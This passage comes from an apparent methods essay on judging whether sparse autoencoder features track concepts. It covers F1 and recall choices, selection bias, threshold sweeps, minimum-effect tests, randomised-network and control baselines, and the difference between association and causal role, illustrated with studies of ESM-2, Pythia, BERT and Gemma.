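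Measuring recall per domain is a sensible correction for a feature that marks a fixed position within every domain, but it also makes high recall much easier to achieve by chance. A feature that fires at random on 1% of amino acids will hit a domain of 300 amino acids about 95% of the time. If such domains make up 10% of all amino acids, the random feature has an F1 of 0.18 with recall per domain and 0.02 with ordinary recall. It still fails the cutoff because its precision is low. For long domains, passing therefore depends almost entirely on precision, which must be above one-third when recall is 1.

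ProtSAE keeps ordinary recall but uses an artificially balanced dataset. For each of 15 biological concepts, Liu and colleagues collected 5,000 proteins with the concept and 5,000 unrelated ones, then reported the F1 scores of the ten best features. Here, a feature that always fires has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so it would pass InterPLM's cutoff of 0.5 despite containing no information about the concept.

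A feature that scores high on balanced data can also score much lower when the concept is rare. If a feature fires on 90% of proteins with a concept and 10% of those without it, its F1 is 0.9 on a balanced set but would be 0.15 in a database where 1% of proteins have the concept. ProtSAE's comparison between types of SAE is still meaningful because it used the same data for every method, but its F1 values shouldn't be compared directly with InterPLM's.

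### The bias from choosing the best score

As with correlations, picking the feature and threshold with the highest F1 favours combinations that scored well partly by chance, so their F1 on the same data is, on average, higher than it would be on new data.

Features can pass a threshold by luck, and rare concepts show this most clearly. Simon and Zou kept concepts with more than 10 domains in their validation data, or with more than 1,500 amino acids. Suppose a concept has 11 domains, and 100 features each have a precision of 0.4 and a 50% chance of firing in any given domain. Their true recall is 0.5, so their true F1 is 0.44. The best of the 100 will usually find 9 or 10 of the 11 domains by luck, which raises its measured F1 to about 0.54 or 0.56. It passes the cutoff of 0.5, although its true F1 is below it.

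On 11 new domains, the chosen feature again has an even chance of finding each one. It would need to find at least 8 to keep its F1 above 0.5, which has a probability of about 11%. Reporting the score on new data therefore removes most false passes, but not all.

Trying several activation thresholds adds to the bias, though usually less than searching through features. The firings at a threshold of 0.6 are a subset of those at 0.5, so chance tends to raise or lower the scores at neighbouring thresholds together. Trying eight thresholds therefore gives far fewer chances of a high score by luck than trying eight unrelated features.

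Simon and Zou guard against this bias by splitting 50,000 proteins into two halves. They choose the best feature for each concept on the validation half and report its F1 on the test half. They count a feature only if its F1 is above 0.5 in both halves. It is unclear from their description whether they also fixed the activation threshold on the validation half, but because they had only five values to choose from, this should matter little except for very rare concepts.

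A more serious problem is that the halves may not be independent. Swiss-Prot contains many families of proteins with similar sequences, and a random split will put members of the same family in both halves. A feature that fires on one family by accident would then fire on it again in the test data. Splitting by family would be a stricter check, for the same reason that researchers should keep tokens from one document in the same half.

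Liu and colleagues mention only one evaluation set per concept in describing the ProtSAE scoring, so they seem to have chosen the threshold and computed the reported F1 on the same proteins. With 10,000 proteins per concept, the resulting bias is probably small. The balanced prevalence affects their scores much more.

### Sweeping the association threshold

Once every pair has a score, researchers can repeat the count at different association thresholds. This matters most when deciding which of two SAEs is better. The next table uses invented numbers to show how many features in each of two equal-sized dictionaries have a correlation with some concept that exceeds the cutoff.

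| Cutoff | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| r > 0.1 | 4,100 | 2,300 |
| r > 0.2 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| r > 0.3 | 620 | 640 |
| r > 0.4 | 210 | 390 |
| r > 0.5 | 60 | 220 |

At a cutoff of 0.2, dictionary A has 36% more features that track a concept than dictionary B. At 0.4, B has nearly twice as many as A. The ranking reverses because A has many features with weak associations, while B has fewer features but more strong ones. A paper that reported only one cutoff would make one of the dictionaries look better overall. If one dictionary had the higher count at every cutoff, the choice of cutoff wouldn't affect the ranking.

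Comparing scores directly sometimes avoids the dependence on a threshold. Parsan and colleagues found that SAEs on a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters had a feature with an F1 above 0.5 for 233 of 476 concepts. On the version with 8 million parameters, two types of SAE had such a feature for 72 and 95 concepts. When they compared scores concept by concept, the larger model scored higher on more than 400 concepts, with an average improvement of 0.25. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of 0.5 as the threshold.

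The comparison also depends on whether researchers count concepts or feature–concept pairs. On the small model, the SAE that covered 95 concepts had 844 pairs above the cutoff, whereas the one that covered 72 had 287. The first SAE therefore covered about a third more concepts but had almost three times as many pairs. Similarly, when Melander and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, more components had a correlation above 0.2 with an image class. But the sum of a class's components had a similarly high correlation with the class at every dictionary size, so the extra components were probably redundant.

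Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, swept thresholds for measures based on weights instead of correlations with labels. They calculated which tokens each SAE feature makes a language model more likely to predict. They called a feature "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. They found no natural gap for a cutoff in any of the three measures. After inspecting features by hand, they set each cutoff at the measure's median in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and applied it to every layer.

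They then raised the percentile from 25 to 75 in steps of 5, making all three cutoffs stricter together. They repeated the analysis on the input side, using the tokens a feature recognises instead of those it predicts, with cutoffs from an early layer. The table shows the average share of features that passed.

| Percentile | Gemma-2-9B, output side | Llama-3.1-8B, output side | Gemma-2-2B, input side | Gemma-2-9B, input side |
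|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.5% | 33.4% | 48.8% | 44.9% |
| 45 | 29.4% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 25.6% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 25.2% |
| 75 | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The share of semantic features clearly depends on the cutoff. On the output side of Gemma-2-9B it could be a half, a quarter or a tenth, so "a quarter of the features are semantic" would be a poor summary. The input side even has a small real example of a rank swap. The smaller Gemma model has the higher share up to the 45th percentile, and the larger one has it from the 50th onwards. (Each model has its own cutoffs, so this comparison is rough.)

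Liu and Deng's main claim, about how the share of semantic features changes with depth, is more robust. On the output side, Gemma's share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end, while Llama's starts near zero and climbs. To test whether these patterns depend on the cutoffs, Liu and Deng ranked the layers by share at each cutoff and correlated each ranking with the one at the 50th percentile. On the output side, this rank correlation never fell below 0.95. On the input side, it fell as low as 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B over the full range, but stayed at 0.88 or above for all the models between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

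Rank correlation compares only the order of the layers. It would still be 1 if a stricter cutoff made the difference between the middle and final layers much smaller without changing the order. The sweep therefore supports the claim that some layers have more semantic features than others, but does not show how large the differences are.

Liu and Deng also gave a language model features that had passed all three cutoffs or failed all three, and asked it to judge whether each feature's top tokens had one coherent meaning. The model's judgments agreed with their classification well beyond chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. But this test left out the features that passed only one or two cutoffs, which are the hardest to classify, so the high agreement is weak evidence that the cutoffs are in the right place.

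A sweep shows whether a conclusion depends on the threshold, not whether the association is important. The feature with a correlation of 0.005 with French would pass every cutoff in a sweep from 0.001 to 0.004 but still be useless for finding French text. A feature that responds to accented letters might pass every cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5 for French, but the sweep would not show that "French" is the wrong name for it. Researchers also have to justify the range of a sweep, because almost any conclusion is stable over a narrow enough range.

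### Tests against a smallest effect of interest

Researchers can combine significance tests with effect sizes by testing against a floor instead of zero. The floor is the smallest effect of interest, meaning the weakest association that would still matter for their claim. The test checks whether sampling error alone could plausibly explain an estimate above that floor.

Fisher's transformation, which gave the confidence intervals for r, makes this a short calculation. With an observed correlation r, a floor r₀ and an effective sample size n, the test statistic is

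z = (½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) − ½ · ln((1 + r₀)/(1 − r₀))) · √(n − 3).

Suppose r = 0.12, the floor r₀ = 0.10 and n = 10,000. The transformed correlations are 0.1206 and 0.1003, and multiplying their difference of 0.0202 by about 100 gives a z of about 2.0. The test is one-sided because only correlations above the floor support the claim, and the p-value is about 0.02. Against a null hypothesis of zero, the same correlation would have a z of about 12. There is therefore overwhelming evidence of some association, but moderate evidence that it exceeds 0.10.

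The next table compares the smallest correlations that pass the two tests at the 5% level, both one-sided.

| Effective n | Smallest r significantly above 0 | Smallest r significantly above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.151 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.116 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.102 |

As the sample grows, the required value in the last column falls towards 0.10 instead of zero. More data therefore make the test more precise without making it easier for a trivial association to pass, which addresses the main objection to significance tests in large samples.

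An equivalence test evaluates the opposite claim, that any association is too small to matter. Researchers run two one-sided tests, one for whether the correlation is below 0.10 and one for whether it is above −0.10. If both are significant, they can conclude that the correlation lies within those limits.

For the weak French feature with an effective sample size of 91,000, the z for the harder of the two tests is about 29, so the feature's correlation is well below 0.10. With the same correlation of 0.005 but only 100 independent tokens, the p-value for that test would be about 0.17, and the sample would be too small to rule out a meaningful association with French. An ordinary significance test on this small sample would give a non-significant result, which people often misread as evidence of no effect.

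A confidence interval gives the same information. With r = 0.12 and n = 10,000, the 90% interval runs from 0.104 to 0.136, entirely above the floor of 0.10. If the whole interval lay between −0.10 and 0.10, the association would be too weak to matter by the chosen standard. If the interval included 0.10, the data would not settle whether the association is strong enough to matter.

These tests still need the earlier corrections for searching many features and for dependence between tokens. If the feature with r = 0.12 came from a search through 16,384 features, a Bonferroni correction would raise the smallest passing correlation from 0.116 to about 0.145, and the feature would fail. Like a confidence interval, the test accounts only for sampling error. A different corpus or labelling method could easily change the correlation by more than 0.02, the feature's margin above the floor.

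The hardest part is choosing the floor. One option is to require an effect larger than the crud factor, the typical correlation between features and arbitrary concepts in the same corpus. Another is to start from the intended use. Suppose a company uses a feature to flag messages for human review, and reviewers can tolerate three false alarms for every real case it flags. Precision must then be at least 0.25. If the feature must also catch half of the real cases, the two requirements correspond to a phi of about 0.35 for a rare concept. Testing precision against 0.25 and recall against 0.5 would be clearer than testing phi.

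Because r depends on prevalence, researchers need to specify the corpus as well as the floor, and to choose both before they see the results. Otherwise they could easily place the floor just below the estimate.

### When small effects matter

The main objection to a floor is that it may exclude features that matter. One reason is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides a concept among several features instead of giving it a single one. Suppose ten features split a concept evenly, each firing on a different tenth of its occurrences and nowhere else. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is

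2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.18.

All ten features fail a cutoff of 0.5, although together they detect the concept perfectly. If the concept is rare, however, each has a phi correlation of about 0.32 and an IoU of 0.1, so all ten would pass a correlation cutoff of 0.2 and an IoU cutoff of 0.04. Computing recall per domain, as InterPLM does, would raise their scores if each feature marked a different position in every domain, but not if each responded to a different tenth of the domains.

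Suppose ten features each fire on a different small share of French text, never fire on other text, and together cover all French text. Each has a low F1 for the concept "French". One view is that the low F1 is correct because the label is too broad. A feature that fires only on French recipes would have a much higher F1 if the concept were "French recipes". Another option is to score the features as a group that counts as firing whenever any of the ten fires, which gives a precision, recall and F1 of 1. Researchers should choose the group on one part of the data and score it on another, because there are many more combinations of features than single features, so searching through them is more likely to turn up a high score by chance.

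*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of SAE features on ten classes of photographs and on restaurant and shop reviews rated one to five stars. For the tench, a type of fish, the best single feature in a standard SAE had an F1 of 0.446, while a group of five reached 0.768. For one-star reviews, a group of three raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590.

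This confirms that a single feature can understate how well an SAE represents a concept, but it doesn't test the ten-way split. In Zhang and colleagues' groups, an input counts only if all the features fire on it, so adding a feature can remove false positives but can't add occurrences that the others missed. A group of ten features that fire on different occurrences would never fire. In the sparsest SAEs, where few features are active at once, F1 usually fell as the groups grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the features covered different parts of the concept, which is what one would expect from splitting.

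Their results also suggest, in reply to the objection, that the weakness of a single feature may come from the type of SAE. With standard SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with a group of features. But when they included SAEs that keep only the K most active features for each input, 12 of the 15 scored best overall with a single feature. If the type of SAE is the cause, a different SAE could be a better solution than a lower cutoff.

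The same paper's analysis of Gemma-2-2B gives a closer example of splitting, with the first letter of a token as the concept. The main feature for a letter often fails to fire on words that begin with it, and other features fire instead. Many of these respond to one word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". In some SAEs, each accounted for only about 1% of the main feature's misses, but together they accounted for 50% to 71%. Any reasonable association threshold would exclude such a feature as a detector of the letter h. That seems right, since "home" is a better name for it, but someone who studied only the features above the threshold would not see which features fire on the words the main feature misses. The real splits are also messier than the ten-way example, because about half of the tokens on which these features fire begin with another letter.

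Small correlations can also be useful when a concept is very rare. If a concept occurs in 100 of a million inputs, a feature that fires on all 100 and on 1% of the rest has a phi of only about 0.10. But it narrows the search to about 10,100 inputs without missing any occurrences, which could save reviewers 99% of their work. For this purpose, reviewers need a floor for recall and a limit on the false-firing rate rather than a correlation floor of 0.10.

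Noisy measurements are another reason for small correlations. Suppose researchers find a correlation of 0.10 between a language model's feature and the brain activity of people reading the same text. Brain recordings vary a great deal even when the same person reads the same sentence twice. If the correlation between two recordings of the same text is only 0.05, random noise dominates the signal, and no feature could have a high correlation with a single recording. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of this reliability:

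0.10 / √0.05 = 0.45.

The feature could therefore have a correlation of about 0.45 with the repeatable part of the brain's response. If the reliability were 0.8, the corrected correlation would be only 0.11, so a low correlation alone does not suggest a strong association hidden by noise. Researchers need repeated recordings to estimate the reliability. The correction multiplies the sampling error as well as the correlation, by about 4.5 in the noisy case. It also does not remove confounders. If both the feature and the brain respond to word length, the corrected correlation will include that shared response.

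## Comparison with randomised networks and other baselines

The tests and floors discussed so far compare an association with zero or with a fixed value such as 0.10. But a network that has learned nothing can also contain features that correlate with a concept, sometimes strongly. Suppose the feature that best tracks French text in a trained model has a correlation of 0.45, and the same search in an untrained copy of the model finds a feature with a correlation of 0.40. Both correlations are well above zero, but training accounts for little of the association in the trained model.

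### Why untrained networks score well

Text already contains many concepts, and an untrained language model still gives each token its own vector. Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, and each has a random vector of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two different ones is usually within about 0.07 of zero, while the dot product of a vector with itself is 1. A feature that has the vector for "le" as its weights and fires when the dot product exceeds 0.2 will almost certainly fire only on "le".

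A feature in a randomised network might fire on every "le" token and nothing else. If "le" makes up 5% of French tokens and hardly ever appears in the rest of the corpus, the feature detects French with a precision near 1 and a recall of 0.05. When French is rare in the corpus, the feature's correlation with French is about √0.05, or 0.22. That would pass the cutoff of 0.2 that Melander and colleagues used for image classes, even though the network was never trained on text.

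Random layers preserve much of this information. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, adds its output to its input, so part of the token's original vector passes through. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a more general argument. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

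Wx = (WD)z.

The directions are new but the strengths are the same, so an SAE may still recover them. In toy experiments, a small random network even made word vectors easier to rebuild from a few features. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of their input or add to it.

### Three tests on BERT and Pythia

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

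*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this mistake with the random network mentioned earlier, whose activations correlated with sentiment over 300 sentences. The network was a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model from Google. Correcting for multiple tests would probably rule out that correlation, but it would not rule out the "le" feature, whose association with French is real.

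The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

With B = 100 random networks, if three score at least as high as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

The experiments apply this test to probes, small models that learn to predict a label from a layer's activations. For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe on every layer. All the pretrained layers beat random guessing with a large effect size, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 random reinitialisations of the model. At a cutoff of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained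 one at every layer.

This is probably because counting words already gives a fair guess at sentiment. An average of random token vectors still depends on how often "wonderful" and "terrible" occur, and a probe can learn to weight the two differently. The trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, so it may be real but too small to establish with 1,000 sentences.

For parts of speech, the probes labelled individual tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only there was it significantly higher than with the random networks. Effect sizes were much smaller against the random networks than against a baseline that always guessed the most common label. The paper cautions against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. The comparison estimates what the trained layers add, whereas much of this information is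 available from the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and survives a pass through random layers.

The third experiment measured how well a linear probe on Pythia-160M could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The 100 random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only their later weights were random. The embeddings alone gave an R² (share of variance explained) of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the randomised baseline.

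A Z of 25, like the 954 standard deviations in the clustering study, does not measure how large the contribution is. The gap in R² would be 0.05 if the standard deviation between random networks were 0.002, and 0.125 if it were 0.005. The result also depends on keeping the trained embeddings, which give this baseline some of what the model learned about places.

### Protein annotations and single amino acids

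A randomised baseline scores much lower on concepts that no single token reveals. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias of the protein model ESM-2. They trained new SAEs on the shuffled model and scored the features in the same way as those from the original model.

The randomised models had no features with an F1 above 0.5 for any Swiss-Prot concept, while the best layer of the trained model had 2,548. But the randomised models had hundreds of features strongly associated with individual amino acids. Amino acids are the tokens of a protein model, so a feature for one of them is equivalent to the "le" feature. Recognising a kinase domain, by contrast, requires combining information from many positions.

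This is good evidence that matches to the database annotations depend on learned weights. However, the zero counts only features above a cutoff, so random features might still reach an F1 of 0.3 or 0.4 for some concepts. Simon and Zou also tried 20 training settings per layer for the real model and only six for the randomised ones, a somewhat wider search. Neither point is likely to explain a gap of thousands of features. The amino-acid result is a reason for caution about the many language-model concepts that can be identified from a few words.

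### Explanations of features in random transformers

Heap and colleagues tested how well automatically written explanations fit SAE features in trained and random language models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in three ways. The first replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, the second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and the third used the model's weights from before training. A control kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred, which removed any stable link between a token and its activations.

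For each of 100 features per SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation from examples, then used it to predict whether marked tokens in other examples would activate the feature. The score was the AUC of these predictions. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest model, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

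Explanations of features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well, but the features were different. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the random networks, most features at every depth fired mainly on a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". In the trained model, entropy rose with depth, and some features had both a high entropy and an accurate explanation.

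A feature can get a good explanation score just because it is easy to describe. A feature that fires on the word "papers" is very easy to describe, and it tracks that word as well in a random network as in a trained one. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. They point out that SAEs had found much more meaningful structure in chess-playing models with trained weights than in those with random weights, perhaps because useful chess concepts do not correspond to rare tokens the way many language concepts do.

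### Random directions in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE, either the encoder, which computes the features' activations, or the decoder, which rebuilds the model's activations from them. One baseline froze the decoder at random directions. A second trained each decoder direction but kept it close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A third froze the encoder at random directions and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

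The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. In the probing test, the researchers picked the feature whose mean activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, then trained a classifier on that feature alone. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In the causal-editing test, they swapped feature values between inputs and scored whether the model's answers changed as intended. The table gives results for one type of SAE, with standard deviations over three training runs.

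| SAE | Variance explained | One-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. This conclusion is too strong, because the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline in the table does well on both probing and causal editing. Taking the best of several noisy baselines for each test also favours the baselines, just as picking the best of many features exaggerates its score.

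In the paper's own significance tests, which covered two types of SAE, three layers and five versions of the baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the 19 non-significant comparisons are weak evidence of equality. For the frozen decoder in the table, the difference in probing accuracy is 0.029, with a 95% interval from about −0.025 to 0.083, so the data are compatible with both no advantage and an advantage of eight percentage points.

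The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for judging whether features track concepts, because the association depends on when a feature fires, and the other two baselines still train the encoder. The frozen encoder's probing accuracy was 0.083 below the fully trained SAE's (interval about 0.03 to 0.14), so training the encoder does help. But the best of the random features still achieved about three-fifths of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. Reporting only the trained SAE's accuracy of 0.721 would make it look much more successful at isolating concepts than it is.

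### Control tasks and word identity

Using a deliberately meaningless task as a baseline for probes is older than SAEs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe with enough capacity could learn parts of speech whatever the network had learned. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, which a probe can learn only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

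On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The choice of baseline could also change a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

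Later researchers disputed what the control measured. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control is a trivial memory task unlike natural language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, but the other experiments suggested the opposite.

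A single feature with one activation threshold can memorise very little, so probe capacity is a smaller problem for it. A control that keeps a simple cue and removes everything else is more useful here. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain, so one control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, with an average advantage in AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

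The same method would work for a French feature. Researchers could shuffle the French labels among all occurrences of "table", which appears in both French and English, and do the same for every other token. The shuffled labels would keep any association that comes from the token's identity. The correlation would stay at 0.22 for the "le" feature, because every occurrence of "le" has the same label, but it would fall for a feature that recognises French from context.

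### Choosing a baseline

These baselines hold different things constant, so a difference from one of them supports a different claim than a difference from another.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Network and activations | Feature and concept are related |
| All weights random | Text and architecture | Training strengthened the association |
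| Random layers, trained embeddings | Text, architecture and embeddings | The trained layers add information |
| Random directions, trained network | The network's activations | The feature is better than an arbitrary direction |
| Labels shuffled within each token | Token identity | The feature responds to context |

The "le" feature in a random network would easily pass the earlier permutation test, which shuffles the labels, so passing it is not evidence of learning. A researcher who claims that an SAE has found a French feature should compare it with random directions in the same layer, since any direction in a trained model may carry some information about language. To claim that the model learned to recognise French, the researcher also needs a comparison with a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partly trained versions of a model, which can help to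 show when in training an association appears, and random rotations of the activations. A linear probe can undo a rotation, so its accuracy should not change, but each neuron becomes a mixture of the original neurons. Rotations are therefore suited to testing claims about single neurons.

Several of these baselines need no new training of the language model, and some need at most one pass over the text. The random-network baseline takes more compute for SAEs, because a random network needs its own SAE.

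### Reporting the difference

Once researchers have a suitable baseline, they should report how far the real score exceeds it, with a confidence interval. Suppose the best French feature in a trained model has a correlation of 0.45. The same search in 20 randomised networks finds best features with an average correlation of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and none reaches 0.45. The p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which looks marginal, but it would be 0.005 if 200 such networks gave the same results. The Z-score is 7.5 in both cases, which looks overwhelming. The difference of 0.15 is easier to interpret than either because it is in the same units as the correlation and does not depend on how many randomised networks the researchers ran or how much their scores varied.

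Researchers can estimate a 95% interval for the difference between the trained and random networks' correlations by repeatedly resampling whole documents and random networks, computing both correlations on the same documents each time. If the difference is 0.15 and its standard deviation across resamples is 0.015, the interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.18. The search must be the same for both kinds of network, with the same number of features, the same choice of activation thresholds, and fresh documents for the final scores. The interval applies only to the one trained network, so a claim about networks of this kind in general would also need several training runs.

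The two raw scores should appear alongside the difference. A three-point improvement in accuracy halves the errors if it is from 94% to 97%, but hardly matters for most purposes if it is from 54% to 57%.

### When a random network is too strict or too lenient

Subtracting a random network's score can hide real associations. A feature that fires on every occurrence of "papers" and on nothing else tracks that word perfectly. If a random network has an equally good feature, the difference is zero, but the description of the trained network's feature is still correct. The trained network may also use the feature in ways that the random one can't. The random network can even score higher, since a trained network may discard details of the input that it doesn't need. A small difference is therefore evidence against the claim that training produced the association, but much weaker evidence against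 the claim that the association exists.

In other cases, the baseline is so poor that almost anything would beat it. One of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder SAEs on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of 0.500. Another, with random directions drawn from a different distribution, reached 0.685. The fully trained SAE scored 0.798, so its advantage was either 0.30 or 0.11, depending on the distribution used. Heap and colleagues likewise found that re-randomised weights gave results closer to the trained Pythia model's than its weights from before training did. They suspect this is because the re-randomised weights had the same scale as the trained ones.

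Even a well-made random network can be too weak a baseline for concepts that depend on context, because it has not learned to combine words. A trained feature can easily outscore it without tracking the concept it is named after. For example, no feature in InterPLM's randomised models passed the F1 threshold for any database concept, but the two misnamed beta-barrel features in the trained model did.

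## Whether a strong association shows what a feature responds to or does

The two beta-barrel features have the wrong names even though their association with the protein family is real and comes from training. Researchers who think an association is never enough by itself have this kind of error in mind.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 French and 1,000 English sentences, and a feature fires on every sentence that contains an accented letter. It fires on 900 of the French sentences and on 20 of the English ones, which have words like "café". Its phi with French is 0.88, far above every correlation cutoff discussed so far, and the p-value is practically zero. But the feature responds to accented letters rather than to the language, so it doesn't fire on the 100 French sentences without accents.

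Here, anyone who reads the 120 exceptions can tell what the feature responds to. If every French sentence had an accent and no English one did, phi would be exactly 1, and no analysis of the corpus could tell a French feature from an accent feature. Someone would have to write new sentences, such as French ones without accents and English ones with them.

### Three claims about one feature

"This feature tracks French" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

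| Claim | Evidence needed | Result for the accent feature |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts French | Association with the labels on a given corpus | Phi of 0.88 |
| It responds to French, not to a correlate | Texts in which the language and its usual companions vary separately | Fires on accented English, silent on unaccented French |
| It affects the model's output | A change to the feature's activation while the model runs | Unknown until someone tries it |

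A strong association between a feature and a concept doesn't show that the feature responds to the concept, and a feature that does respond to it may not affect the model's output. For example, a feature could respond to French but have no effect on the output because later layers get the same information from other features. A feature can also affect the output without responding to the concept it is named after. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives the example of a feature that detects the word "wait". Raising its activation could make a model write "wait" more often, and the model might then recheck its work, even though the feature carries no information about reasoning.

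### Reasoning features and the words that accompany reasoning

The same study is the most thorough test of whether features respond to the concept they predict. It requires that a genuine reasoning feature be much more active on reasoning than on other text, not respond to stock phrases such as "let us consider" when no reasoning is present, and stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

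The researchers took 1,000 passages from each of two datasets of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, all 64 tokens long. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and picked the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, the mean d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

Such values are medium to large by convention, but features with these values aren't necessarily reliable detectors. If a feature never fires on web text and has the same strength whenever it fires, it needs to fire on only 24% of the reasoning passages to reach a d of 0.8. In one configuration, the 100 features with the highest AUC had a mean AUC of 0.67. The study therefore tests moderate associations, and its results may not hold for a feature with a phi of 0.88.

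For six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one reasoning dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. Even before any intervention, this was a reason to doubt that the features track reasoning in general, since features that do should rank high on both datasets. However, the count leaves out features that ranked just below the top 100 on one dataset.

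The researchers tested each candidate by finding the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into 500 web passages and compared the activations with those on 500 unaltered web passages. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens (less than 5% of a passage) at the start or replacing three random words, and kept the one with the largest effect.

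The study's headline result is that 45% to 90% of candidates activated after the insertion. This range is for the 14 main configurations and counts every feature with an insertion effect of at least d = 0.2. Its classification also allows stricter cutoffs:

| Insertion effect | 14 main configurations | Llama 3.1 8B (2 configurations) | Gemma 2 (4 configurations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0.2 | 45–90% | 67–83% | 43–56% |
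| d ≥ 0.5 | 29–75% | 43–55% | 8–20% |
| d ≥ 0.8 | 23–66% | 26–37% | 1–8% |

Two more configurations, which brought the total to 22, repeated one of the main ones but ranked features by AUC or by how often they fired. In these two, 95% and 96% of candidates had a d of at least 0.2, so switching to another effect size did not produce better candidates.

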